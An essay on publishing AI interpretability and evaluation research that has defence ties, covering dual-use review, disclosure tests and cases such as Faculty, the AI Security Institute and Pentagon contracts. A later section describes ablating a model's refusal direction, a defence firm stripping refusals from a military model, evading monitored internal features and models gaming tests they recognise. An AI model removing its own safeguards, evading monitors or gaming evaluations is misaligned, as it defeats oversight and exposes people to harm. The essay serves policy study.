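# Publishing AI interpretability and evaluation research with defence-sector ties: dual-use review, disclosure and precedents

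## Dual use, AI safety research and the defence sector

AI safety researchers study whether artificial intelligence systems will behave as people intend, and how to correct them when they do not. Universities and AI companies do much of this research, and some of it comes from people whose employers, funders or partners work for armed forces. When those people publish, their findings might help someone do harm, and readers may want to know about the military connection whether or not the findings are dangerous. Nuclear physicists, influenza researchers and cryptographers faced similar problems before AI researchers did.

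### Interpretability and evaluation

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit its training data. Engineers design the training process, but nobody writes the rules the model learns, so people can observe what a model does without knowing why. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the model to explain, predict or change its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with "only observing" a model's outputs.

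Their history of the field gives a simple example from the mid-2010s, when researchers inspected the neurons (small units that each produce a number as the network reads) in an earlier type of language network. Some neurons tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, and others tracked brackets or the length of the line. The network had learned about quotation marks from the text without anyone teaching it about them.

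Most neurons don't correspond to a single concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) mentions neurons that respond to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of neurons, with the combinations overlapping. Researchers therefore often look for these combinations. Once they find one, they can strengthen or suppress it and see how the network's behaviour changes.

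Evaluation researchers design and run tests that measure what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. For example, a tester might give a model a hundred programs, each with a known security flaw, and count how many flaws it can exploit without help. The count gives the developer some idea of the danger before release, but it may not be very accurate. According to *AI Forge* (2026), a research guide from the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict real-world performance, partly because a capable system can learn that it is being tested and game the test.

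The two fields are not sharply separated. DARPA classifies some work as interpretability even though it doesn't involve examining the model's internals, such as tracing a late failure back through a long record of the system's actions.

### Two meanings of dual use

People in arms control and export control call a technology dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) uses typical wording when it describes knowledge, components and systems "whose functions span civilian and defense or security applications". In wider debates about technology and society, the two uses are a good one that the developers intended and a harmful one that they did not. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) set out both meanings in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, adopt the second, and add that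 military use is not necessarily misuse.

AI researchers disagree even on the second meaning. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) reports on a survey of researchers who work on text-generating software. It cites one definition that covers only "intentional, harmful reuse", and so excludes unintended harm, but it prefers a broader one.

Whether a use is military does not determine whether it is harmful. The Johns Hopkins APL, a university-run laboratory that does much of its work for the US government, has demonstrated a language model that helps soldiers give critical care to the wounded on the battlefield. This is a military use, and its purpose is to keep people alive. A fraudster who clones a voice to rob a pensioner does harm without any military involvement. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a system that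 engineers built for mapping floods may later support border surveillance. The people under surveillance may be worse off even if no armed force takes part.

Knowing that a use of technology is military is not enough to decide whether it is misuse. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, an open-source flight controller, in drones that destroy themselves on their targets, and that the Islamic State used commercial drones and open-source software for attacks in the Middle East. Both used openly available tools for violence, but someone who thinks Ukraine is lawfully defending itself will call only the Islamic State's use misuse.

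Civilian and military AI are especially hard to separate because they share methods, staff, computing infrastructure and testing practices. The laboratory with the battlefield-care model now uses the same language-model training code in its work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and, as Johns Hopkins APL (2026) reports, to build models for "multiple warfighting domains". Nearly all research on general-purpose models is therefore dual-use in the civilian-and-military sense, so the label cannot help anyone decide whether to publish a particular paper. The beneficial-and-harmful sense is useful for that decision, although, unlike the first sense, it requires a judgement about harm.

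### Dual-use review and publication control

A dual-use review assesses whether somebody could misuse research and what to do about it. It can take place before or during the research, or before publication. "Dual-use" here means that the work could be used for both benefit and harm. Righetti and Boulanin borrow the steps from risk management. Reviewers ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. They can then accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it (for instance by leaving out problematic details), or pass it on by alerting a government or their own research community. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before formal review, screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks. Righetti and Boulanin found no such screening on arXiv, the server that roboticists and most AI researchers use.

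Publication control is any rule or agreement that delays, edits, restricts or forbids publication. It is separate from review, which produces a judgement about a paper. Reviewers may examine a paper closely and restrict nothing, and a sponsor may use a contractual right to delay a paper for commercial reasons without anyone having considered misuse. DARPA's guide to AI Forge was subject to publication control. Every page is stamped "approved for public release, distribution unlimited", which means an official had to clear the text before outsiders could read it.

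Scientists already go through several other checks, but none of them covers misuse. Peer reviewers judge whether the work is sound and interesting, so they can approve a paper that gives accurate instructions for doing harm. Ethics review of human-subjects research protects the people who take part in a study, and a paper about a model's neurons usually has no participants. Conflict-of-interest disclosures cover money or loyalties that might bias the research, not the danger of its content.

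*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) suggests another kind of body, a board that would assess the "civil-military implications" of AI projects, modelled on those for biosafety and human subjects. The board would address the influence of defence institutions over civilian science, which is a separate concern from the misuse of a single finding.

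### Why armed forces want this research

Armed forces have their own reasons to pay for interpretability and evaluation, because they already depend on models they did not build and cannot see into. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, through a Palantir software platform during the American military campaign Operation Epic Fury. The US Department of Defense had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

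An officer who relies on an AI model has much the same problem as a hospital that does, because when the model makes a mistake, someone needs to find out why. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two such mistakes: a health chatbot reassures a patient who has a serious symptom, and an image classifier labels a military installation as harmless infrastructure. The classifier could also make the opposite mistake and label a civilian building as military.

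*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that uncertainty about how a weapon functions affects which uses of it are legally permissible. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit is poorly placed to judge whether an attack will spare civilians. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* quotes a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI that leaders will not adopt, and operators will not use, systems that routinely fail or behave unpredictably.

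DARPA's AI Forge programme gives the most detailed picture of what the military wants. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. It objects that many current interpretability methods give only correlations ("this feature mattered"). It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, so that operators can predict, explain and audit what a model does. In evaluation, it wants tests that deliberately disturb a system, and estimates of rare catastrophic failures as well as average scores. Most civilian safety researchers would support these goals. DARPA justifies the funding by arguing that industry neglects such problems because they bring no quick profit. That seems only partly right, since the Federation of American Scientists' memo cites several interpretability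 results from the leading AI companies.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order President Trump issued in June, also requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and tells them to prioritise research to that end. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". This definition does not limit what the objectives can be. A steerable model is safer for whoever steers it, but whether it is safer for other people depends on those objectives.

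It is less clear how much the Pentagon wants assurance in practice. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding. The department also told staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match its users' intentions. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in service. The office that helps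 teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the answers do not suggest that the department puts assurance first.

Even where the interest is sincere, some safety researchers will dislike its purpose. The GAO notes that the department's responsible AI policy treats trust as a way to speed adoption. Better assurance may make each military system less likely to fail and therefore lead the military to deploy more of them. Interpretability research cannot settle whether that improves safety, because the answer depends on what one thinks of the systems.

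### Hazard and affiliation

A paper with defence ties therefore raises two questions. The first is whether publishing its content would give someone a new means of doing harm. The second is what its authors should tell readers about the tie. The table considers each of two hypothetical papers, first with civilian authors and then with military-linked ones.

| | No military tie | Military tie |
|---|---|---|
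| **Harmless content** | A university group with civilian funding reports a neuron that tracks quotation marks. There is nothing to restrict and no tie to state. | A defence contractor's staff report the same neuron. There is nothing to restrict, but the authors owe readers the name of their employer. |
| **Hazardous content** | The university group has a tested recipe for removing a model's refusal to help with weapons. The paper needs a dual-use review; there is no tie to state. | The contractor's staff have the same recipe. The paper needs the same review, and the authors owe readers the tie as well. |

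A published method is equally useful to someone who copies it, no matter who developed it. Righetti and Boulanin's factors for judging the likelihood of misuse are consistent with this. They include how mature the work is, how openly it is released, and how much skill a stranger would need to reuse it, but not who employs the researchers.

A real paper comes close to the harmless case with a tie. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, wrote an interpretability paper on finding and steering the concepts inside models that handle text and images, and a leading computer-vision conference accepted it for 2026. Nothing in its topic marks it as weapons work. (Livermore belongs to the Department of Energy, so it is arguable whether its name counts as a military tie at all.)

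The two questions are slightly related. A sponsor that builds weapons may have paid for a study because it saw a use for it, which gives a reviewer reason to look more closely. A tie can also affect how far to trust a result. An evaluation by a laboratory whose client wants to field the model deserves the same extra scrutiny as a drug trial paid for by the manufacturer. These are reasons to ask further questions, but reviewers still have to answer them by examining the work itself.

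Some scientists think a defence tie matters even when a paper's content is harmless. FONAS, a German association of researchers on disarmament and security, takes this view in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), which calls for a stronger separation between civilian and military research. A reader who agrees would want to know the authors' employer even for the paper on quotation marks. A review of hazards would not address that reader's concern, whether or not one shares it.

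The opposite mistake, overlooking dual-use risk in civilian research, is probably easier to make. Civilian authors with no defence funding have no tie to declare, and their referees will be checking whether the method works. Of the four papers in the table, the university group's recipe is the most likely to be published without anyone asking what it could be used for.

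## What counts as a military-linked affiliation

A military-linked affiliation here means a tie between a paper's authors and a defence ministry, armed force, military intelligence agency or defence contractor, through employment, money, data, access or ownership. An employee of a defence contractor who publishes a paper on neural networks plainly has such a tie, and a student whose supervisor holds an army grant has a weaker one. The case is less clear for an engineer at an AI company where another department sells to the Pentagon. The definition is broad, and many of the ties it covers make no difference to a particular paper, so it needs a second test of whether the tie is material, meaning that a reader who knew of it would have good reason to read the paper differently.

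### Six kinds of tie

How much control a tie gives the military party depends on who sets the research question, who can stop the authors from publishing, and who uses the result. The table shows typical answers, but individual agreements vary.

| Tie | Who sets the question | Who can stop publication | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment by a military body or defence contractor | The employer, though some laboratories let staff pursue their own ideas | The employer | The employer, and everyone else if the paper comes out |
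| Research grant | The researchers, within a topic the funder advertises | Usually only the authors | Everyone, including the funder |
| Contract for a product | The customer for the product, the company for its other research | The company, and sometimes the customer if the paper draws on the contract work | The customer, and often the company's other clients |
| Classified data or access | The researchers or whoever holds the data | The government that classified the material | Mostly people with security clearance |
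| Ownership or investment | The company's managers, who answer to the owners | The managers, and in practice a majority owner | The company and its customers |
| Evaluation partnership | The partners together | Either partner, if the agreement or secrecy law allows it | Both partners, and often the model's developer |

The amount of military funding researchers receive is a poor guide to how much control the military has over what they publish. A professor with a large defence grant may be free to publish everything, while an unpaid adviser who has read one classified file may need official permission to publish anything that draws on it. Many organisations also have more than one of these ties. Scale AI, which helped to build a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, sells software and data services to the Pentagon.

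It seems better to classify an organisation by what it does than by which ministry it belongs to. A literal reading of the definition might exclude the staff of Lawrence Livermore, the Energy Department's weapons laboratory, but they design weapons for the armed forces, so Livermore counts as military-linked by this test.

Past employment is a weaker tie than current employment. Adam Beaumont was interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, in May 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes him as a former top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ is itself a borderline case, because it answers to the Foreign Secretary but also supports military operations. Beaumont no longer takes its instructions. He may still have friends there and a duty of secrecy, but it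 would be odd to attach a note about GCHQ to every paper his staff wrote.

### Grants and the label "basic research"

For university researchers the usual tie is a grant, and a common defence of it is that the money pays for basic research, which has no particular application in view. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, compared that defence with what the US Department of Defense writes when it invites proposals. They started with 46,175 funding calls from the federal government's public grants database and kept the 9,292 that came from the department. They then discarded everything except PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. (The Word files they dropped were mostly instructions and templates.)

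That is far too much to read closely, so they used software to find the documents worth reading. They built a search engine that could filter by keyword, date and agency. They grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, to find programmes that the department reissues regularly. They also sorted the text into 40 topics with a topic model, a statistical method based on which words tend to occur together. Then they read three recurring programmes that the department classes as basic research, and a selection from the 101 documents that a search for "AI" returned for DARPA.

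Defence agencies' calls for basic research often mention military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research" but requires it to be "related to long-term national security needs". It also aims to train students "for the defense workforce". An Army call for basic research on lidar (laser sensing) suggests that the results could support "field artillery targeting". A Navy call puts basic and applied AI research into one programme with little distinction between them.

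Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" lets researchers avoid moral questions. Researchers who think of a project as basic can regard it as unconnected with any use, and so need not ask about its use in war. Yet to win the grant, they had to explain how the project serves the Defense Department's needs. Universities can also define weapons research narrowly. Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science distinguishes weapons research from other military research, and has counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as the latter because the university did not put weapons on it.

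They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a funding call praises a technique, names a flaw that stops it working in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix the flaw. In 2017 and 2018, the calls treated deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, as too fragile for military use, and several forbade applicants to use it. From about 2020, the department's calls presented deep learning as inevitable and its unreliability as the flaw to fix. A 2022 DARPA call describes trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". Interpretability and evaluation researchers work on this flaw, so the argument applies to them more than to most computer scientists.

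The study is good evidence of what the department hopes to buy, but weaker evidence of what researchers do with the money. It covers calls, not awards or results, and academics are practised at using a funder's language to describe work they already wanted to do. Widder and colleagues call their analyses "indicative" and acknowledge that investigating the contracts would deepen the work. They do not count how many of the 7,187 documents mention the battlefield, so it is unclear how typical the artillery example is. They also did not interview grant-holders for the study, so the claim about moral shelter is an interpretation of the calls. Some grant-holders may have thought hard about military use and decided that they approve of it.

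There is also a good case for military funding of open science. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, and its policy is that this research should by default carry no publication restrictions. It allows restricted projects in separate, non-academic units, and in academic departments only by exception. When a university publishes freely, a hospital or a peace campaigner can use the results as soon as the Army can. If universities refused the money, some of the work would probably move to contractors and government laboratories, where fewer outsiders would see it, and some would not happen. Avoiding all military-funded ideas would also mean giving up a lot of computer science, since the department was arguably the first major investor in AI.

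I think open publication answers only part of the objection.

 The funder has still helped to choose the question, and that is where the evidence from Widder and colleagues is strongest.

### Faculty's safety testing and drone work

A company can do safety research for one client and military work for another. In *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, Jolly (2025) reported in The Guardian that Faculty, a London AI consultancy, had tested models for the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and was also developing AI for military drones.

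Much of the evidence came from an announcement by Faculty's business partner Hadean, a British startup, that the two companies were working together on "subject identification, tracking object movement" and swarms of autonomous drones. According to the full Guardian story, which Rainbow Radio republished as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), the work was understood not to include weapons targeting. When the newspaper asked whether Faculty was working on drones that could use lethal force, the company did not answer, citing confidentiality agreements.

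Faculty's spokesperson said that the company helps its defence partners "create safer, more robust solutions", has rigorous ethical policies and follows the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI. The spokesperson also pointed to a decade of work on AI safety, including on terrorism and child sexual abuse. Two months later, Coulter (2025) interviewed Andrew van der Lem, the head of Faculty's defence team, in *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*. He said of the Guardian story that many people had "treated it as an advert". He also said that Faculty works only with countries allied with the UK and that employees can opt out of defence projects, and he estimated that dozens might. About 70 of the company's roughly 400 staff worked in the defence unit.

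The opt-out affects the classification. A Faculty employee who tests chatbots and has declined defence work still works for a company with a defence business, but no defence client directs their work. In November 2024 the institute hired Faculty to survey how people use language models for crime and other undesirable purposes. The institute set that question and wanted the answer for its own work on safeguards. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a defence client was involved.

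Faculty's more obvious conflict of interest was commercial. It resold OpenAI's models and had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. The government argued that Faculty was "not conflicted through the development of their own model", which does not address the reselling. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at Bristol, said that such companies should explain how they keep their advice independent and avoid exploiting what they learn from the institute in their other work. The second concern also applies to defence, because a firm that learns how a model's safeguards fail could use that knowledge for a military client, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

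The Guardian disclosed in its story about Faculty that its owner, the Scott Trust, invests in a venture fund that is a minority shareholder in the company. The disclosure was right because the article was about Faculty. But not every ownership link should count as a military-linked affiliation, because it would be absurd to classify The Guardian as military-linked over this investment.

Accenture (2026), the consulting and technology company, announced on March 16 that it had completed its purchase of Faculty. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer, and more than 400 Faculty staff joined a company of about 784,000 people. In the announcement, Accenture mentioned Faculty's work for the National Health Service and on clinical trials, but not its defence unit. If the same researchers now publish under Accenture's name, readers will find it harder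 to guess that the researchers' close colleagues work on defence.

### The AI Security Institute and Dstl

The institute has its own defence tie, a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the partnership in February 2025, when ministers gave the institute its present name. The stated purpose was to assess the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told the UK Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the institute would share its research with allies.

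The AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry, so its staff do not work for the armed forces. It is less clear how much Dstl influences what they study or publish. *Our Research Agenda* lists Dstl among the partners who give the institute insight into existing threats. The institute writes that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. It also leaves out the details of its research on dual-use science, but it does not attribute either decision to Dstl. A civilian body studying chemical and biological misuse would have reason to withhold some details anyway.

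Some AI Security Institute staff also need access to secret information. The institute's job advertisement for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a deadline in September 2026, requires Developed Vetting, one of the UK's highest security clearances. It lists experience with Dstl or the Ministry of Defence as an advantage and offers opportunities to publish. Whoever takes the job will probably be able to publish only some of their findings.

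In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, although the government had announced only that the partners would assess risks. The concern is reasonable, because testing what a model can do for an attacker also gives some idea of what it could do for a country's own forces.

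A shared network is a much weaker tie than a joint project. Plexal, a partner in the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research, lists Dstl, GCHQ, the institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast among the other partners. Oxford's place in that network does not give its historians a military affiliation. It makes more sense to consider the institute's papers one at a time and ask whether Dstl took part.

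### The AI companies' Pentagon contracts

The same problem arises on a larger scale with the companies that build the leading models. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, but gave few details. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

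Under the contracts, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreements provided for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The companies also had to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. This meant giving the Pentagon predictions of what might go wrong with future models, which is close to what safety researchers at these companies publish. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

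Under the broad definition, every paper from a company with a defence ministry contract has a military-linked affiliation. Labelling all of these papers would be of little use, because a study of how children learn from chatbots would get the same label as a study of target recognition, and readers would soon ignore the label.

A military contract can be relevant to some of a company's papers and not to others, as a dispute over one clause shows. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a contract document included a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not include it. None of the released documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document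 was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. An OpenAI paper explaining how refusal works inside a model would therefore concern something a military customer had specifically requested, and readers should know that.

Ties also change quickly. Anthropic signed its contract in July 2025, then fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two legal provisions. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements for classified work with eight other companies, according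 to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the plan to replace Claude on classified systems.

A federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful in August. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, along with Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. A list of military-linked companies drawn up in 2025 would therefore have been misleading a year later. A paper should be classified by the state of the tie while the authors were doing the work.

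### When a tie is material

To decide whether a tie is material, authors can put the questions about control to the paper itself:

1. Did the military party shape this paper's question, or supply money, data, staff or access for the work?
2. Could it have stopped, delayed or changed the paper?
3. Does it have a specific use for the result, or something specific to gain or lose from it?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the tie is material. The word "specific" matters in the last question because armed forces want reliable and steerable AI in general, so without it nearly every interpretability paper would qualify, including those by researchers with no military contact. A use is specific if a contract, a funding programme or a request from the military party calls for that kind of result.

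The questions should cover the time from the start of the work to publication, plus a period before the work began. Medical journals commonly ask authors about the previous 36 months, which seems sensible here too. Contracts under negotiation should also count, because a company hoping to win one has something to gain.

The table shows how the test applies to several papers. The Faculty survey, the institute's persuasion study and the paper by Widder and colleagues are real, and the others are hypothetical.

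| Paper | Possible tie | Is it material? |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty surveys the criminal use of language models for the institute | Faculty's drone work | Probably not, unless a defence client receives the findings. Faculty's business with OpenAI matters more. |
| Faculty tests how well models track moving objects in video | Faculty's drone work | Yes. Its work with Hadean includes object tracking. |
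| The institute and Dstl measure how far a model helps with chemical weapons | The partnership with Dstl | Yes. Dstl supplies staff or expertise. |
| The institute finds that chatbots can change people's political opinions | The partnership with Dstl | No, unless Dstl or another military body took part. |
| OpenAI researchers explain how a model comes to refuse a request | OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Yes. The Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. |
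| OpenAI researchers study how children learn from chatbots | OpenAI's Pentagon contract | No. |
| Widder and colleagues criticise the Pentagon's funding calls | Gururaja's military funding | Yes. The paper is about the funder. |

The last case is unusual because the funding did not pay for the paper. Gururaja states in one sentence of the acknowledgements that military money partly supports his work but was not specifically associated with this project. Any influence from the money would probably have made him less critical of the Pentagon, and the paper is critical of it, but the tie is still relevant.

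A dispute with the military can be material too. Suppose Anthropic's researchers published evidence that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The company has been in court with the Pentagon over that very use, so the finding would help its case. The finding could still be right, but readers should know about the dispute, just as they should know about a rival's military contracts if that rival reported the opposite.

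Outsiders often do not know what a contract contains, so the authors or their employer have to apply the test. If a confidentiality agreement prevents an author from naming a client, the author can usually still state that a defence client has an interest in the work. Junior researchers may not know what their company sells and to whom, so the employer should tell them before they submit a paper.

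The test works least well for large companies. A firm that wants to keep an important military customer may steer its whole research programme towards that customer's needs, or away from embarrassing topics, without anyone interfering in a particular paper. Each paper could then pass the test even though the tie had influenced which papers were written. Companies could partly remedy this by maintaining a public list of their defence contracts. The list would also help readers who object to military work on principle and want to know about an employer's ties regardless of a paper's topic.

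## When interpretability findings are dual-use

Authors should disclose a material military tie, but the tie does not make their findings dangerous. In this section, "dual-use" means having both beneficial and harmful uses. An interpretability finding can lead to harm in three main ways. It can help engineers build more capable models, help someone weaken a model's safeguards, or make a weapon or surveillance system reliable enough to deploy.

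### Three routes to harm

Findings about why a network performs badly also suggest how to improve it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studies the tendency of language models to give a lot of weight to the first words of a text, whatever those words mean. This tendency can make a model less accurate and harder to compress, so understanding it is "directly relevant for model performance". Most people welcome better models, but some safety researchers think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. They count any speed-up as a harm, though one that nobody could trace to a single paper.

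A more direct risk is that published findings can help attackers weaken safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also monitor a model's internal activity for signs of danger. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers publish how refusal works, an attacker with access to the model can look for requests that do not trigger a refusal. An attacker who knows which internal features are monitored can try to avoid activating them. Methods for correcting false information stored in a model can also be used to insert false information.

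The remaining route involves no attacker, only a customer using the technology as intended. Suppose an army has a targeting system that sometimes mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, and its commanders refuse to field it. An interpretability researcher finds that the system relies on snow in the background, engineers correct this, and the army deploys it. Each strike is now less likely to hit a farmer, but the army may carry out strikes it would not otherwise have attempted. Whether that is a harm depends on the war and on what the army would have used instead. Similarly, correcting a face-recognition system that makes too many false matches to be useful might help a government track dissidents.

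A military tie makes this fielding route much more likely. A defence sponsor often has a particular system in mind, staff who can apply the result and the authority to deploy it. The funding calls that Widder and colleagues studied fit this pattern because they offer money to fix whatever stops a technique from working in the field. A tie matters less for the other routes. AI companies have more reason than a defence ministry to turn findings into better general-purpose models. People who strip public models of their safeguards can work from civilian papers, though a tie matters more if the military customer itself wants weaker safeguards.

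Civilian research can reach the military even when the researchers have no defence ties. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in a range of open models depends largely on one internal feature, which anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) can disable. Their funders included the Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support, which back AI safety work. Less than two years later, a defence company applied the finding to its own model, as FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*.

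The company, EdgeRunner AI, asked US Army veterans to write 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might refuse as unsafe. It tested 31 public models on them, one of which refused 98.2%. EdgeRunner's own military model, built on an open model from OpenAI, answered only 3%. After the company disabled part of the refusal mechanism, the model answered 69.5%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

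FitzGerald and colleagues consider all these questions legitimate, since soldiers often need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They advocate removing only the refusals that interfere with a mission, but their edit also reduced refusals of harmful requests with no military content. On a separate set of such requests, the edited model refused 57%, compared with 95% for the most lightly edited version. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason. It found that models represent different kinds of refusal differently, but adjusting any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much.

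The EdgeRunner experiment therefore combines two of the routes, since the company weakened safeguards to make a model useful to soldiers. It was a test and does not show that any army unit has used the edited model.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing research will increase or reduce misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it because AI researchers had been borrowing arguments from computer security, where people who find a software flaw usually publish it after giving the maker time to fix it. They doubted that the same reasoning held for AI.

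Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with independent discovery. If attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another, publication gives them little. The same applies to defenders. A large technology company with many researchers may already know what a paper reports, and there is no point in warning people about a misuse that everyone can foresee. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular version of this argument, that another group will soon publish the same result anyway, because every group could use that excuse. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

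The next factor is how easily an attacker could use the knowledge. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or further skills. Defensive research may also be easy to turn into an attack, as when a detector's design shows people how to evade it. The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The form of the release affects who those people are. A new insight mostly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

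Under this framework, publication helps defenders more if it prompts more people to look for a solution, if a solution exists, and if that solution is easy to distribute. Software flaws are often easy to fix, because a company can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a different system. Many misuses of AI are similarly hard to fix because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who cloned a chief executive's voice to defraud a company exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can remove.

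Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps "in a significant fraction of cases". They reason from the general properties of AI, without measuring actual misuse. They also leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so even a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may be worth publishing. Their framework also fits the fielding route poorly. A defence ministry that deploys a more reliable weapon is not exploiting a flaw that somebody could fix, so a reviewer has to judge the weapon itself.

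The framework works well for safeguards, and the answer depends on who holds the weights. If a company runs a model on its own computers, outsiders cannot edit the model, and the company can repair it for everyone at once. If the company releases the weights, anyone can download and alter them. Hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual misusers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developers of such models cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can keep the old version. A good fix may not exist either. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

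Arditi and colleagues defended publication mainly on the grounds that people already knew how to remove an open model's safeguards by training it further. The new method was simpler and cost less than $5 in computing for a large model, but they believed that it made removal only "marginally" easier and did not "substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing weights. They also thought policymakers should know how fragile the safeguards were.

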